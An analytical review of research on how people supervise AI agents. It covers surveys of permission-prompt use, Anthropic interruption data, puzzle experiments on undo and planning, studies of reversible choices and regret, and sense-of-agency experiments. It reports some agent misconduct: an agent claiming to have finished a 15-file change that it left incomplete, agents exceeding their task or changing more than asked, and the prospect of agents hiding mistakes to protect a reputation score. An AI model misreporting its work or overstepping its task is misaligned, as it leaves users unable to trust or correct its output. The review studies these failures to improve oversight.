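| Form of supervision | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Interrupting, redirecting or stopping the agent as it works | 69.2% |
| Checking the result at the end | 52.3% |
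| Setting limits in advance | 50.5% |
| Letting the agent run with little active monitoring | 40.2% |
| Reviewing changes step by step | 30.8% |
| Watching which files the agent reads | 26.2% |

Given these percentages, at least ten people must have chosen both interrupting the agent and letting it run with little monitoring. Some practitioners evidently watch some tasks closely and others hardly at all. About 70% paid more attention when the work was important or risky. Deadlines had the opposite effect. One interviewee described having three hours to deliver something, reading none of the code, and shipping it once it passed a test.

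Of the respondents, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them, and 20.6% approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, and the researchers suspect the true share is higher. More people reported checking the agent's work afterwards. In the full sample, 73.9% reviewed its changes themselves and 67.0% consulted its logs or the reasoning it displayed. However, 42.1% of those who answered the later questions sometimes skipped the reasoning or stopped reading it early because they were tired, short of time or overwhelmed by the amount.

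Practitioners considered whether an action was reversible before allowing it, and 69.2% were less willing to let an agent delete files. Being able to undo an action did not always reassure them. One interviewee kept backups and used Git but still preferred to delete files personally.

The study recommends that permission prompts show whether and how the user can reverse an action. In Claude Code, prompts would have to distinguish edits, which a checkpoint can undo, from deletions by shell command, which it generally cannot. Subagents need similar attention because their mistakes are hard to notice and undo. An interviewee complained of being unable to tell what subagents were doing, and Claude Code's checkpoints miss most of their edits.

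All these figures are self-reported. The researchers recruited respondents through professional contacts and social media, which may have attracted people with strong opinions about permissions. Respondents may also have overrated themselves. In the survey, 73.0% claimed to understand agents' behaviour fully, but almost half of the interviewees, who had to explain it in their own words, described partial understanding or none.

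### More monitoring or less checking

The rise in interruptions is the best evidence for Anthropic's view that experienced users actively monitor the agent, since users who had stopped paying attention would have little reason to interrupt it more often. In the practitioner survey, interrupting or redirecting the agent was the most common form of supervision, which also fits this view.

But even experienced users let about 91% of turns run without interruption. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* concluded from the same data that these users grant more freedom without intervening much more often. Many interruptions also have nothing to do with catching a mistake. In a sample of 500,000, Claude attributed 32% to users supplying missing technical context or corrections, 17% to the agent being slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% to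 the user having enough help to continue alone. If the same proportions hold for experienced users, they interrupt to provide context or corrections in about 3% of turns.

The comparison with new users is also uneven because a new user who refuses an action at a permission prompt has checked the agent's work, but her refusal does not count as an interruption. She stops making those checks when she switches to automatic approval, and four more interruptions per 100 turns may replace only a few of them.

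Experienced users might also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks, as Anthropic acknowledges. For example, if new users' work contains errors in ten of every 100 turns and each of their five interruptions catches one, they catch half of the errors. If experienced users' harder work contains errors in 30 turns, their nine interruptions catch at most 30%, so they would miss a larger share of errors despite interrupting more. If their work had errors in only ten turns, the same nine interruptions could catch 90%.

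The most experienced users in the data are also unusual in how heavily they use the agent. Anthropic included only people who signed up after 19 September 2025 and published the results five months later, so reaching 750 sessions required about five a day. People who use an agent this heavily may have interrupted it more from the start, rather than learning to do so with experience.

On Anthropic's public API, people also appeared to be less involved in more complex tasks. Claude found signs of human involvement in 87% of tool calls for the simplest tasks and 67% for complex ones, though it sometimes saw involvement where there was none. But users can reasonably check less as an agent improves. Among Anthropic's own employees, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

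Experienced users approve fewer actions one by one, but the evidence doesn't show whether they still catch as many mistakes. To find out, researchers would need to measure the share of an agent's errors that users catch while they can still undo them. With the users' consent, researchers could plant harmless errors in the agent's work and record who finds them and how quickly. They would have to follow the same people for several months and give them tasks of similar difficulty. If users are monitoring actively, the share they catch should hold steady or rise as they switch to automatic approval. If they are checking less, the share should fall, and they should take longer to find the errors they do catch.

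Records from ordinary use could help too. Anthropic reported interruptions, but not how often users refused an action or restored a checkpoint. If a user restored a checkpoint two minutes after a bad edit, that would suggest she was watching or reviewed the work promptly. If she reversed the edit through Git three weeks later, the records could show whether she had opened the file in the meantime and missed the error, or had never opened it.

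## Puzzle experiments on whether easy correction reduces planning

A user who can restore a checkpoint may check the agent's work less closely, and may also think less before giving the instruction. Puzzles are convenient for studying the second effect because a computer can record every move and the length of the pause before it, and researchers know the fewest moves needed to solve the puzzle.

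### Making undo slower

In *Planning and the user interface*, O'Hara and Payne (1999) varied only how long participants had to wait to undo a move. Participants solved a slide-jump puzzle, in which counters slide or jump along a row into an empty space. Those with the slower undo planned more and solved the puzzle in fewer moves.

The other two experiments slowed down the whole task. One used the eight-puzzle, a three-by-three grid with one gap and eight numbered tiles that the player slides into order. After every move, the computer briefly locked the player out. The other imposed similar delays on an office administration task. In both, people planned more and found shorter solutions, so the effect is not limited to puzzles.

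In *Paying the price works*, Morgan and Patrick describe their 1998 study of the eight-puzzle. Some participants moved a tile with one keypress, while others had to type a string of characters. The second group paused longer between moves, made fewer moves, and talked more about their plans when asked to think aloud.

O'Hara and Payne explain these results as a sensible trade. When a move is cheap to make or correct, trying it out costs less than working out in advance whether it is right. Suppose that thinking takes c seconds and lowers the chance of a wrong move from q to q′, and that a wrong move takes u seconds to make and undo. Thinking saves time only if

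(q − q′)·u > c

For example, suppose a player who guesses between two moves is right half the time, and four seconds of thought would make her right 90% of the time. Thinking makes a wrong move 40 percentage points less likely, so on average it saves time only if a wrong move sets her back more than ten seconds. She should guess if it sets her back one second and think if it sets her back 15.

Research on decision-making contains a similar idea. Marcy (1990), in *Accountability of the Decision Maker*, builds on a 1978 model by Beach and Mitchell, in which people choose a way of deciding by weighing its drawbacks against its benefits. On that reasoning, a reversible decision should get less analysis than an irreversible one, because a mistake does less harm.

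### More planning without better results

A player who makes more moves can still do better. Suppose one player solves an eight-puzzle in 31 moves of one second each. Another finds the shortest solution, 17 moves, but thinks for five seconds before each one-second move. If the number of moves doesn't matter, the first player has done better, finishing in 31 seconds rather than 102.

Extra planning may not reduce the number of moves. In *The influence of goal-state access cost on planning during problem solving* (Waldron, Patrick and Duggan, 2011), people rearranged coloured blocks to match a target pattern. In the most demanding condition, they had to move the mouse over the target and wait 2.5 seconds to see it. These participants planned more of their moves in advance than people who could always see the target, but they needed just as many moves.

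Morgan and Patrick suggest reasons for this. In the first of Waldron's two tasks, there were many easy routes to the target, so planning had little benefit. In the second, the pattern may have been too hard to remember. On each problem, participants looked at it about 12 times, which took about 37 seconds in total.

Morgan and Patrick therefore tried the same delay with an easier target. In their version of the Tower of Hanoi, players move four discs of different sizes between three pegs and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. Thirty-six students each solved 20 problems, all of which could be done in 15 moves. This time, the students who had to wait for the target needed fewer moves and solved more of the problems perfectly. In a second experiment, a ten-second interruption also disrupted people's work less when they had the delay.

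| What took longer | Task | Planning in advance | Moves | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entering a move | Eight-puzzle | More | Fewer | The 1998 study |
| Undoing a move | Slide-jump puzzle | More | Fewer | O'Hara and Payne |
| Continuing after a move | Eight-puzzle | More | Fewer | O'Hara and Payne |
| Seeing the target | Two block puzzles | More | No fewer | Waldron and colleagues |
| Seeing the target | Tower of Hanoi | More | Fewer | Morgan and Patrick |

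The slide-jump experiment is the only one that changed how easily people could undo moves and nothing else. The others support the broader point that delays of a few seconds can change how people approach a problem.

How a designer encourages planning also matters. In the doctoral thesis *Interfaces to Encourage Look-ahead*, Chambers (2006) made people enter at least three moves at a time in the eight-puzzle. This did not improve their solutions and may have made them worse. A scoreboard that rewarded people for planning further ahead worked better, reducing the number of moves without changing the total time. Requiring an agent's user to fill in a plan before every task could fail in the same way as the three-move rule, because she can complete the form without thinking harder.

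Trying things out can also be a good way to learn. Chambers describes an experiment by Burns and Vollmeyer in which participants controlled the water quality in a simulated tank by adjusting three inputs, without knowing what each one did. Some had target values from the start, while others just explored. The explorers understood the system better and later hit the targets more accurately, including new ones. Such exploration is more practical when mistakes are easy to correct, and it might also help someone learn what an agent can do.

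### Mistakes that cost nothing

An experiment by van Nimwegen, van Oostendorp and Tabachneck-Schijf, in *The role of interface style in planning during problem solving*, separates the number of mistakes from the final result. Thirty-two students moved coloured balls between boxes under rules they had to discover for themselves. For half of them, the program greyed out the buttons for illegal moves. For the others, every button looked available, but illegal moves had no effect.

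Van Nimwegen and colleagues also told half of each group to work as fast as possible and not worry about mistakes, and the other half to think hard and plan carefully. Among students without greyed-out buttons, those told not to worry attempted about 164 illegal moves on average in the first version of the puzzle, compared with 82 for those told to plan. The gap disappeared in later versions, perhaps because everyone had learned the rules by then. Neither the instructions nor the buttons affected how many puzzles the students solved or how long they took.

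Students who had to discover the illegal moves answered about two of three questions about the rules correctly, while those with greyed-out buttons answered one. In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, a similar difference was still present eight months later. These results show that two groups can perform equally well and still differ in how much they understand. They do not show how undo affects learning, because greying out a button prevents a mistake instead of reversing it.

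That difference could matter later for someone supervising an agent. Suppose two users both get a working sales report from their agents. One has learned that the agent counts refunds as sales unless told otherwise, while the other accepted the report because it looked right after a second attempt. Only the first user will know what to specify when asking for next month's report.

### Delays that help and delays that disrupt

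Delays had similar benefits in a much older experiment with a realistic planning problem. Seven, Boehm and Watson (1971), in *A Study of User Behavior in Problemsolving with an Interactive Computer*, had 20 people work with JOSS, an early interactive computing system. Twelve of them were locked out for a while each time they received results. People with a five-minute lockout produced better work in less time than those with free access, and used less computer time. An eight-minute lockout was disruptive, especially for experienced users. Each condition had so few people that the exact lockout lengths deserve little weight.

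Gould, Cox and colleagues (2016) found in *Now Check Your Input* that brief lockouts encouraged people to check what they had entered, while longer waits encouraged them to switch tasks.

During a lockout, the person cannot continue, so she loses no time by thinking about her next move. A hold in an email program delays only the message, so the sender can open the next email at once, just as an agent can start its next tool call. A 30-second hold therefore gives the user a chance to cancel, but it may not make her plan more carefully.

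### When the agent works out of sight

Planning less is reasonable in a puzzle because the player sees each mistake immediately and can undo it completely. But an agent's user may not look at the work until the agent has finished, and by then someone may have read a wrong email or used a wrong figure in their own work.

A puzzle board always shows the true position, but someone using an AI agent may also get false feedback. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, collected complaints about agents from Reddit. In one, an agent reported that it had finished a change covering 15 files, but the user later found that it had not updated one of them. The researchers also asked 73 experienced users to rate different kinds of failure, and the kinds they considered most serious tended to be the ones they thought would be hardest to notice.

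A user who ignores the chance that a mistake will go uncorrected will plan too little, even if she sensibly weighs the time spent planning against the expected savings. Suppose an agent has a 20% chance of getting a task wrong, and spending two minutes on a clearer instruction would halve that chance. At $30 an hour, the two minutes cost $1. If she assumes she will catch any mistake and reverse it for $5, the clearer instruction saves only 50 cents on average, so she skips it. But if one mistake in ten goes uncorrected and costs $200, the average mistake costs $24.50, and the clearer instruction saves $2.45 on average, which is more than the $1 it costs to write.

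Easy correction may only postpone some of the thinking, since people can keep reconsidering a choice while they can still change it. But this helps an agent's user only if she returns to the work before the undo window closes.

The user also misses much of what a player learns about a puzzle by making bad moves and taking them back. If an agent tries a bad approach, reverses it and tries another, the user may see only the finished result. Her next instruction may then contain the same ambiguity, and the agent may have to guess again.

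Finally, a puzzle player who makes ten unnecessary moves wastes only her own time, but if an agent sends a customer the wrong invoice and then a correction, the customer has to read both and work out which one to pay. A user who considers only the effects on herself will therefore put less effort into instructing the agent than she should.

### Moral hazard for developers

The same problem can arise between an agent's developer and its users. In *Protecting the System, Stranding the User*, Bhatia and Neuman (2026) argue that easy, reliable recovery could tempt developers to let agents guess more often. They call this a moral hazard, the economic term for taking more risks because one is protected from the consequences.

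The argument concerns agents that estimate how likely an action is to match what the user wants. The agent acts if the estimate is above a cutoff and otherwise asks the user. Asking too often annoys users and causes approval fatigue. A developer who knows that the software can quietly reverse mistakes may lower the cutoff, for example from 95% to 80%. The developer gets a smoother product, but other people bear the burdens and risks of the extra rollbacks.

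However, Bhatia and Neuman also recommend basing the cutoff mainly on whether an action is reversible, and accepting more uncertainty when the agent can undo it. A lower cutoff can therefore be a correct response to easy correction, as in the puzzles, and is not in itself a sign of moral hazard. It becomes a problem when the developer ignores harm to other people or lowers the cutoff for irreversible actions too.

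The second mistake could be expensive. Suppose an agent takes 100 actions. An error costs $5 to fix in the 90 that are reversible and loses $2,000 in the 10 that are not. If a single lower cutoff raises the error rate for all of them from 2% to 3%, the extra errors cost an average of $4.50 for the reversible actions and $200 for the irreversible ones. A developer who looked only at the mistakes users reversed would see almost none of the damage.

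Bhatia and Neuman give an example of a loss that no rollback can repair. An agent pays a holding deposit on a rental flat for a user. The letting agency's agent then demands her complete bank history and biometric identification, so a security monitor stops the application. The monitor protects her data, but she forfeits the deposit. They would have the system show her the choice before stopping the application, so she can decide which loss to accept.

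One proposed remedy for moral hazard is to make every rollback count permanently against the reputation score of the agent responsible, even if the software reverses the mistake completely. The lower score would affect how far other systems trust the agent later. The proposal likens this to aviation, where safety programmes record near misses even though nobody was hurt.

Aviation programmes that rely on voluntary reports usually protect people who report honest mistakes, because otherwise many would keep quiet. The proposal's penalty for every rollback could discourage agents from reversing their own mistakes. An agent that reversed a mistake would lose reputation, while one that left it in place would keep a clean record until somebody found it. A user who changed her mind about a hotel could also lower the agent's score. A better system might penalise an agent less for mistakes it reports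 itself than for those other people discover, and not count changes of mind.

### How much of the benefit would carelessness cancel?

Bhatia and Neuman base their warning partly on research on risk compensation, the idea that people respond to safety improvements such as seatbelts or better brakes by taking more risks. They acknowledge that researchers still dispute the size of this effect in its original field, and that nobody has measured it in working multi-agent systems.

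Undo would still be worthwhile if it made people somewhat more careless. In the earlier cost comparison, each action costs $4 on average if nobody catches the errors, and $0.59 if users reverse nine wrong actions in ten. If undo made users and developers so careless that the error rate doubled from 2% to 4%, the cost with undo would rise to $1.08, cancelling about a seventh of the saving. The error rate would have to reach almost 16% to cancel all of it.

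This calculation assumes that people still catch nine errors in ten. If they also check less because they trust the undo button, the saving shrinks faster. With a 4% error rate, if people reverse only half of the wrong actions, undo costs $4.20 per action, slightly more than having no protection would cost at the original error rate. Making more errors while catching a smaller share of them is therefore much more damaging than either change alone.

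### Two studies of people using agents

Two 2026 studies offer some evidence on how people treat risk when they delegate work to agents, but neither varied whether participants could undo the agent's actions.

In *Delegating or Doing?*, Dizon, Sta. Maria and colleagues (2026) asked 73 undergraduates to complete 16 tasks on a website for managing posts and users. Fifty of them could do the tasks themselves or ask an AI assistant. Dizon and colleagues expected students to use the assistant less for tasks that could destroy data, but found no clear sign of this.

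| Type of task | Average messages to the assistant per task |
|---|---|
| Reading | 0.391 |
| Deleting | 0.386 |
| Creating | 0.354 |
| Updating | 0.250 |

The students sent the assistant more messages about deletions than about updates, but the difference could easily be due to chance, and the researchers call the result inconclusive. A message count also cannot distinguish carelessness from extra care, because a student who asks the assistant to confirm which post it will delete sends an extra message. Some students may have felt free to delegate deletions because the website was built for the experiment and they had little to lose.

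Differences between students accounted for about half of the variation in how much they used the assistant. Even among students told to rely on it as much as possible, use varied widely. The researchers conclude that designers should not count on users to hold back from risky requests. They recommend that confirmations, previews and reversible operations be at least as strong when an agent acts as when users click the buttons themselves.

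In the survey by Mittal and colleagues, 73 users each read about five kinds of failure, such as an agent exceeding its task or running on without making progress, and rated each one on scales from 1 to 5. Of the 365 ratings, 187 were for failures the participant had already experienced. People who had experienced a failure rated it 0.60 points less serious than those who found it plausible but had never experienced it, and they were 0.87 points more willing to delegate again.

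Experience may have taught these users that most failures are easy to fix, which would fit the idea that being able to undo mistakes makes people bolder. But the failures they experienced may also have been milder than those the others imagined. The survey recruited only frequent users, so it may have missed people who gave up on agents after a serious loss. An experiment could separate these explanations by randomly assigning people to two groups with the same agent, letting only one group restore earlier versions, and comparing how carefully each group wrote its next instructions.

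One participant was somewhat likely to delegate again after an agent's failure, but became more careful. The agent had changed more than it was asked to, so the participant used Git to discard everything and redid the fix by hand. The participant rated the failure as only slightly serious, but began giving the agent explicit limits and reviewing every change before committing it instead of trusting the agent's summary.

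## Experiments on reversible choices, satisfaction and ownership

Puzzle players plan less when a move is easy to correct, but once they have taken a move back they have little reason to think about it again. By contrast, people who choose a photograph, a pair of shoes or a hotel booking can keep weighing the choice for as long as they can change it. Psychologists have studied how this affects satisfaction, and their results are relevant to whether undo makes people careless.

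### Photographs that students could or could not swap

For *Decisions and Revisions*, Gilbert and Ebert (2002) taught Harvard students to develop photographs. Each student took 12 pictures of life at the university, printed two of them and gave one print away, supposedly as a sample of student work for the project's headquarters in England. Some students were told that the print would be sent at once, so their choice was final. The others could swap prints within a few days, and the experimenter promised to phone them before mailing the one they gave up.

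The students rated how much they preferred one print to the other, first before choosing and again a few days later. Those whose choice was final grew fonder of the print they kept, relative to the other, than those who could swap. Only one student asked to swap, and Gilbert and Ebert left her out of the analysis. About a week after the first follow-up, when nobody could swap any longer, a similar difference remained but was not quite statistically significant. Other students, who were asked only to predict their feelings, expected the chance to swap to make no difference.

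The experiment doesn't show whether being able to swap made students choose less carefully. They knew before choosing whether they could swap, so those with a final choice may simply have chosen more carefully and ended up with a better print.

Gilbert and Ebert used art posters to test whether being able to reverse a choice affects how much people like what they chose. Sixty students ranked nine posters and picked a copy of either their third or their fourth favourite to take home. They then learned whether they could exchange it during the next month. Half of the students predicted how they would rank the posters 15 minutes later, and the other half wrote about the posters for 15 minutes and ranked them again. Among those who wrote, the chosen poster rose in the rankings only if the choice was final. The students had all chosen under the same conditions, so the difference must have arisen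 after they chose.

The result is not very strong, because the comparison only just reached statistical significance and the rankings were only a rough guide to what the students wanted. Of the 29 students who ranked the posters again, 12 had picked the one they ranked lower.

Gilbert and Ebert then described both versions of the poster experiment to 89 other students and asked which they would rather join. About 66% chose the version with exchanges, in which people had ended up less satisfied.

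Gilbert and Ebert's explanation is that people make the best of what they cannot change. Someone who cannot return a tiny sports car learns to enjoy it, while a buyer who can still return it keeps wondering whether it is too cramped. Gilbert and Ebert accept that being able to change one's mind is valuable when the results of a choice are hard to foresee and a terrible mistake is likely.

### What stays in mind while a choice is open

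Bullens, a Dutch psychologist, and her colleagues looked for the mental process behind this effect. In the first experiment of *Keeping one's options open* (Bullens, van Harreveld and Förster, 2011), ideas connected with a decision came to mind more readily than neutral ones while people could still change it. In the second, people who had made a reversible decision had less available working memory (the capacity to hold and use information for a few seconds). They also felt more regret, which a statistical analysis linked to the reduced working memory, though such an analysis cannot prove that one caused the other.

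*Reversible decisions* (Bullens, van Harreveld and colleagues, 2013) reports three studies of what people think about after choosing. After a final choice, the good points of the chosen option and the bad points of the rejected one came to mind more easily. After a reversible choice, the opposite tended to be true. In Leiden Psychology Blog's *Does the option to reverse a decision really make us happy?*, Bullens gives an example from a skiing holiday. She found the skis she had bought in a sale and could not return perfect, but spent the whole holiday wondering whether her boots, which she could exchange, were a little small.

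Five further studies, in *How decision reversibility affects motivation* (Bullens, van Harreveld and colleagues, 2014), concern motivation. Psychologists distinguish a promotion focus, which is a concern with gaining something, from a prevention focus, which is a concern with avoiding losses and mistakes. The studies looked for signs of each:

- whether people preferred to pursue a goal by approaching success or by avoiding failure
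- whether they favoured speed or accuracy
- whether they responded faster to the overall picture or to details
- whether they felt better about a decision when its reversibility suited their usual focus
- which product features they preferred.

The results "generally support" the idea that reversible decisions strengthen a prevention focus more than a promotion focus. People with a prevention focus should be inclined to check for errors, but none of the five studies asked participants to find errors in someone else's work.

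*Second Thoughts About Decision Reversibility*, a 2016 review by Bullens and van Harreveld, describes the evidence that reversible decisions lead to lower satisfaction and higher regret as unequivocal. This is a strong claim given how little research there is. Bullens's doctoral thesis, *Having second thoughts* (2013), noted that very few studies had compared reversible with irreversible decisions, and much of the later work came from her own group.

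Jens Förster, a co-author of the 2011, 2013 and 2014 papers, was also investigated for misconduct over other work. The Netherlands Board on Research Integrity concluded that a 2012 paper of his rested on manipulated data, according to Retraction Watch's *University requests 4th retraction for psychologist under fire*. Förster denied misconduct (Retraction Watch, *Social psychologist Förster denies misconduct, calls charge terrible misjudgment*, 2014). The University of Amsterdam later asked for a check of four theses he had supervised. In *Evaluating the Scientific Veracity of PhD Theses*, Koopman, Oort and Klaassen (2017) found that Bullens had collected all her data herself. The statistical tests they used did not suit the design of her studies, so the report gives no reason to doubt her results but does not confirm them. Independent replications would be more useful here than further studies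 by the same group.

Science Norway describes a study in which people who actually reversed a decision regretted it more, even when things turned out well. Kirkebøen, one of the researchers, suggests that only people who switch know exactly which option they gave up, and can imagine that it would have been better.

### Does the thinking move to after the choice?

These findings complicate the claim that undo makes people careless. If people think less before a reversible choice and more after it, an experiment that ends at the moment of choice will not measure the later thinking, and people will look more careless than they are. When someone supervises an agent, the later thinking may even be more useful, because it focuses on the faults of an actual result. A user who keeps looking for problems with a hotel booking enjoys it less, but she is more likely to notice that it is for the wrong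 night.

But the evidence for such a shift comes from separate experiments. The puzzle studies measured planning before a move, Bullens and colleagues mostly measured what happened after a choice, and none of them tracked the same person's effort across both stages. *Decisions and Revisions* also reports a result that does not fit the shift. When Gilbert and Ebert asked the photographers how much they had thought about their prints, those who could swap averaged 5.45 on a nine-point scale and those who could not averaged 5.25, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People may think about an open choice without noticing, or the groups of about a dozen may have been too small to show the difference.

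Reversibility can also change the choice itself. In *The effect of option choice reversibility on product option choices and regrets*, participants imagined buying a flat and either added optional features to a basic version or removed them from a full one. Those who could change their selection later without a penalty picked more features and spent more in total. They also expected to be more upset about not acting than about acting, while those whose choice was final expected the opposite. The higher spending suggests that people agree to more when they can back out, though it isn't necessarily careless. A user might likewise give an agent a larger task, with more that could go wrong, because she can undo the results.

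Thinking about a choice also doesn't always lead people to correct it. Bullens suggests that people seldom switch because they already feel that the chosen object is theirs, so giving it up feels like a loss. This reluctance does little harm when the object is a poster, but when an agent drafts a contract, it could lead a user to keep a clause she has doubts about merely because it is already in her document.

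If open choices do take up working memory, a long undo window has a drawback that the earlier comparison left out. A user whose agent has made 30 changes in a day, all reversible for a month, might keep thinking about several of them while she tries to do other work. An interface could let her mark a change as settled and remove it from the list. This would probably give her some peace of mind, but if the software also deleted the saved copy, she would lose her protection against a mistake she discovered later.

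### When the agent made the choice

The participants in these experiments knew what they had chosen and what they had turned down. In the poster experiment, the rejected poster stood against the wall beside the chosen one while they wrote about it. The photographers who could swap expected a phone call about it.

When a user asks an agent for "a hotel near the station", the agent might compare 40 hotels, book one and send a confirmation. The user has no rejected hotel in mind, and may not realise that the agent traded a quieter room for a shorter walk. If an open choice stays on a person's mind because they still mean to settle it, a choice that the user never began to consider has no reason to stay on hers. Undo could then make her less careful with her instruction without making her think any harder afterwards, so more mistakes could go unnoticed.

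On the other hand, she may be quicker to reverse the agent's choice than her own. She put no effort into choosing the booking and may not yet feel that it is hers, so cancelling it should feel less like a loss. But this helps only after she has looked at the booking and found a fault.

Software could recreate some of the conditions of the experiments. A booking confirmation might read, "Booked the Adler for €120. The runner-up was quieter but 15 minutes further away. You can change this until 6 p.m. tomorrow." This gives the user a rejected option and a deadline, but it is unclear whether it would make her reconsider. It could also work for only a handful of decisions per task, because users would not want to read about the runner-up for each of 60 tool calls.

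Irreversible actions raise the opposite concern, that users may talk themselves into accepting an agent's mistakes because nothing can be done about them, and so never report them or tighten the agent's instructions. People also make the best of outcomes they did not choose. Gilbert and Ebert mention voters who come to see the strengths of a candidate they had opposed once the candidate wins.

### Four meanings of ownership

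Designers sometimes worry that people will not "own" what an agent does for them. "Own" can mean at least four things, and experiments so far have mainly measured one of them, satisfaction.

| | What it means | How it can differ from the others |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | Liking the result | She likes the hotel, although she had no part in choosing it |
| Commitment | Intending to stay with the result | She dislikes the hotel but keeps it because moving is a nuisance |
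| Felt responsibility | Accepting blame or credit for the result | She apologises to her colleague for the noise, although the agent chose the hotel |
| Sense of agency | Feeling that she controlled what happened | She has no such feeling, because the agent booked the hotel while she slept |

Delegation regret is another case in which users are satisfied with the result but not with how much control they had. They find the agent's work competent but wish it had asked first.

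The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science distinguishes the sense of agency from the facts about who did something and from a person's considered judgement about those facts. Someone may feel that she caused an event she had nothing to do with, or cause one without feeling that she did. The feeling also comes in degrees. The entry gives the example of clicking a button on a travel website to organise a trip abroad. The person controls the click directly, but the trip depends on a long chain of events she never sees. Few experiments have studied such chains.

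### Measuring agency by the perception of time

Many researchers measure the sense of agency indirectly, with a method called intentional binding. Asking people "Did you do that?" sounds odd when nobody else could have done it, and their answers may reflect how they would like to appear.

In the classic version, a person watches a hand go round a clock face and presses a key whenever she likes. A tone follows 250 milliseconds later. In some blocks of trials she reports where the hand was when she pressed the key, and in others where it was when she heard the tone. Researchers compare these reports with her reports from trials in which she presses the key without causing a tone, or hears a tone without pressing anything. When her own action causes the tone, she places the keypress slightly later and the tone slightly earlier, so the interval between them seems shorter than it was. If she placed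 the press 15 milliseconds too late and the tone 40 milliseconds too early, the 250-millisecond interval would seem to last 195 milliseconds.

In the classic experiments, this shortening, known as binding, disappeared when something else moved the person's finger. Binding is also weaker when people act under coercion or watch somebody else act. Researchers have taken this pattern to mean that binding reflects the sense of agency.

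*Intentional Binding* (Gutzeit, Weller and colleagues, 2023) disputes this because the usual comparison changes several things at once. The person acts in one condition but only watches or listens in the other. Moving the body can itself distort the perception of time, whether or not the person feels in control.

They first replicated the standard finding that the interval before an event seems shorter when people cause the event than when they only watch. Forty participants pressed a key that turned a symbol on the screen yellow after a short delay, and then reproduced the length of that delay. In the comparison condition, they only watched a symbol appear and change colour.

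In their second experiment, people in the comparison condition also pressed a key, and the symbols then changed colour. But the symbols had been changing colour throughout the trial, so this change looked as if it would have happened anyway. Although participants felt responsible for the change only in the ordinary condition, binding no longer differed between the two conditions. Gutzeit and colleagues conclude that the mind may shorten the perceived time between any events that seem to belong together.

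Other findings support their doubts. In a virtual-reality experiment by Suzuki and colleagues, people showed just as much binding when they watched a recording of a keypress as when they pressed the key themselves. One reply is that binding depends on the belief that one event caused another, and that one's own actions are a special case. On that view, binding still has some connection with agency, but it cannot show by itself that a person feels in control. Gutzeit and colleagues' experiment is a serious challenge because they varied how responsible people felt while keeping the action and its apparent effect in place, and binding did not change with the feeling of responsibility.

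### A robot hand that moves the wrong finger

Despite that dispute, an experiment on unexpected steps is relevant because an AI agent often reaches the right result by a route its user did not expect. In *The Sense of Agency as Tracking Control*, Caspar, Desantis and colleagues (2016) tested whether an unexpected step between an action and its outcome weakens the sense of agency even when the outcome is as expected.

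Participants put one hand, in a sensor glove, under a table. On the table, in full view, a robotic hand copied their finger movements almost instantly. Participants learned that pressing one key with the index finger produced one tone and pressing another with the ring finger produced a different tone. In the test trials, the robot sometimes moved the wrong finger and, independently, the computer sometimes played the wrong tone. After each press, participants estimated the delay before the tone, and a shorter estimate counted as stronger binding.

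The table shows the average estimates in the second experiment, which included data from 15 people in its analysis. The true delay averaged 950 milliseconds. The figures for the wrong finger are derived from the published averages.

| | Expected tone | Unexpected tone |
|---|---|---|
| Robot moves the same finger | 878 ms | 930 ms |
| Robot moves the other finger | 923 ms | 918 ms |

The expected tone produced stronger binding only if the robot had also moved the correct finger. Brain recordings showed a similar pattern. The brain's early response to a tone is usually smaller when the person expects the tone, but here it was smaller only after a matching robot movement. Caspar and colleagues conclude that the brain follows each step between an action and its outcome, rather than only checking at the end whether the outcome was as intended.

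The first experiment, with 16 people, supports this less well. When the tone was expected, the robot's wrong movement had no reliable effect on binding. The published averages are also hard to reconcile with the reported statistics. By those averages, an unexpected tone lengthened the estimates by about 45 milliseconds after a wrong movement and 47 after a right one, but the analysis showed an effect of tone only after a right movement. The second experiment is therefore better evidence, though it is small.

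Caspar and colleagues did not ask participants whether they felt in control. They suspect that direct questions make people focus on the outcome, while binding responds more to the steps. If so, someone using an AI agent might say she was in control because the report came out right, even though the steps would have surprised her.

A robotic hand is very different from an AI agent. The robot moved in plain sight about 14 milliseconds after the participant, and the tone followed within little more than a second. An agent may work unwatched for 20 minutes. Binding cannot be measured over such a period, and users cannot react to a strange step they never see. The robot experiments also did not vary whether anyone could undo the outcome. They do suggest testing whether showing users every detour an agent takes makes them feel less in control of a good result.

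### An experiment that would compare approval and undo

None of the experiments above varied whether a person could undo an agent's action and then measured how responsible the person felt for it. Two bachelor's theses from Leiden University come closest. Kovacs's *The irony of decision reversibility* links reversible decisions to more regret and self-blame, and Kunkel's *Choosing the right path* deals with regret and self-credit. Both theses are closed to the public, and their titles refer to decisions, not to an agent's actions.

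Someone who could have cancelled a bad booking and did not may blame herself, and feel worse than someone who had no choice. But a user who approved the booking beforehand may blame herself too. It is hard to guess which user would feel worse, so an experiment would have to compare undo with prior approval directly.

Participants could supervise an agent that books travel for a group of colleagues. Each of them would receive the same brief, write instructions for the agent and then see the same 20 bookings, which the researchers had prepared in advance. One booking would contain a visible error, such as a hotel for the wrong night. Chance would assign each person to one of three groups:

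- **Approval.** Each booking waits until the participant accepts it.
- **Undo.** Each booking takes effect at once, and the participant can cancel it until the end of the next day.
- **Neither.** Each booking takes effect at once and is final.

All three groups would see the same details of each booking, so that better information could not explain one group's advantage. Participants in every group could also flag a booking as wrong, with the same small reward if they were correct and the same small penalty if not. This would measure whether people notice errors separately from whether they can fix them. In the third group, a flag would not change the booking, but it would still show whether the participant had noticed an error.

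The timing of the announcement matters too, as the difference between Gilbert and Ebert's photograph and poster experiments shows. Half of the undo group would learn about cancellation before writing their instructions and the other half only afterwards. Undo would have made people less careful before the booking if the first half wrote vaguer instructions than the second, and more careful after it if both halves checked the bookings more thoroughly than the group with final bookings.

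Felt responsibility is harder to compare because participants who catch an error get a better outcome, and people judge themselves differently after success than after failure. The researchers could therefore add a second problem that nobody could have foreseen. For example, one hotel might look like the best choice by far, and everyone would learn after the last deadline that building work had kept the guests awake. Participants would then rate separately how responsible they felt, how much control they felt they had, how satisfied they were and how likely they would be to use the agent again.

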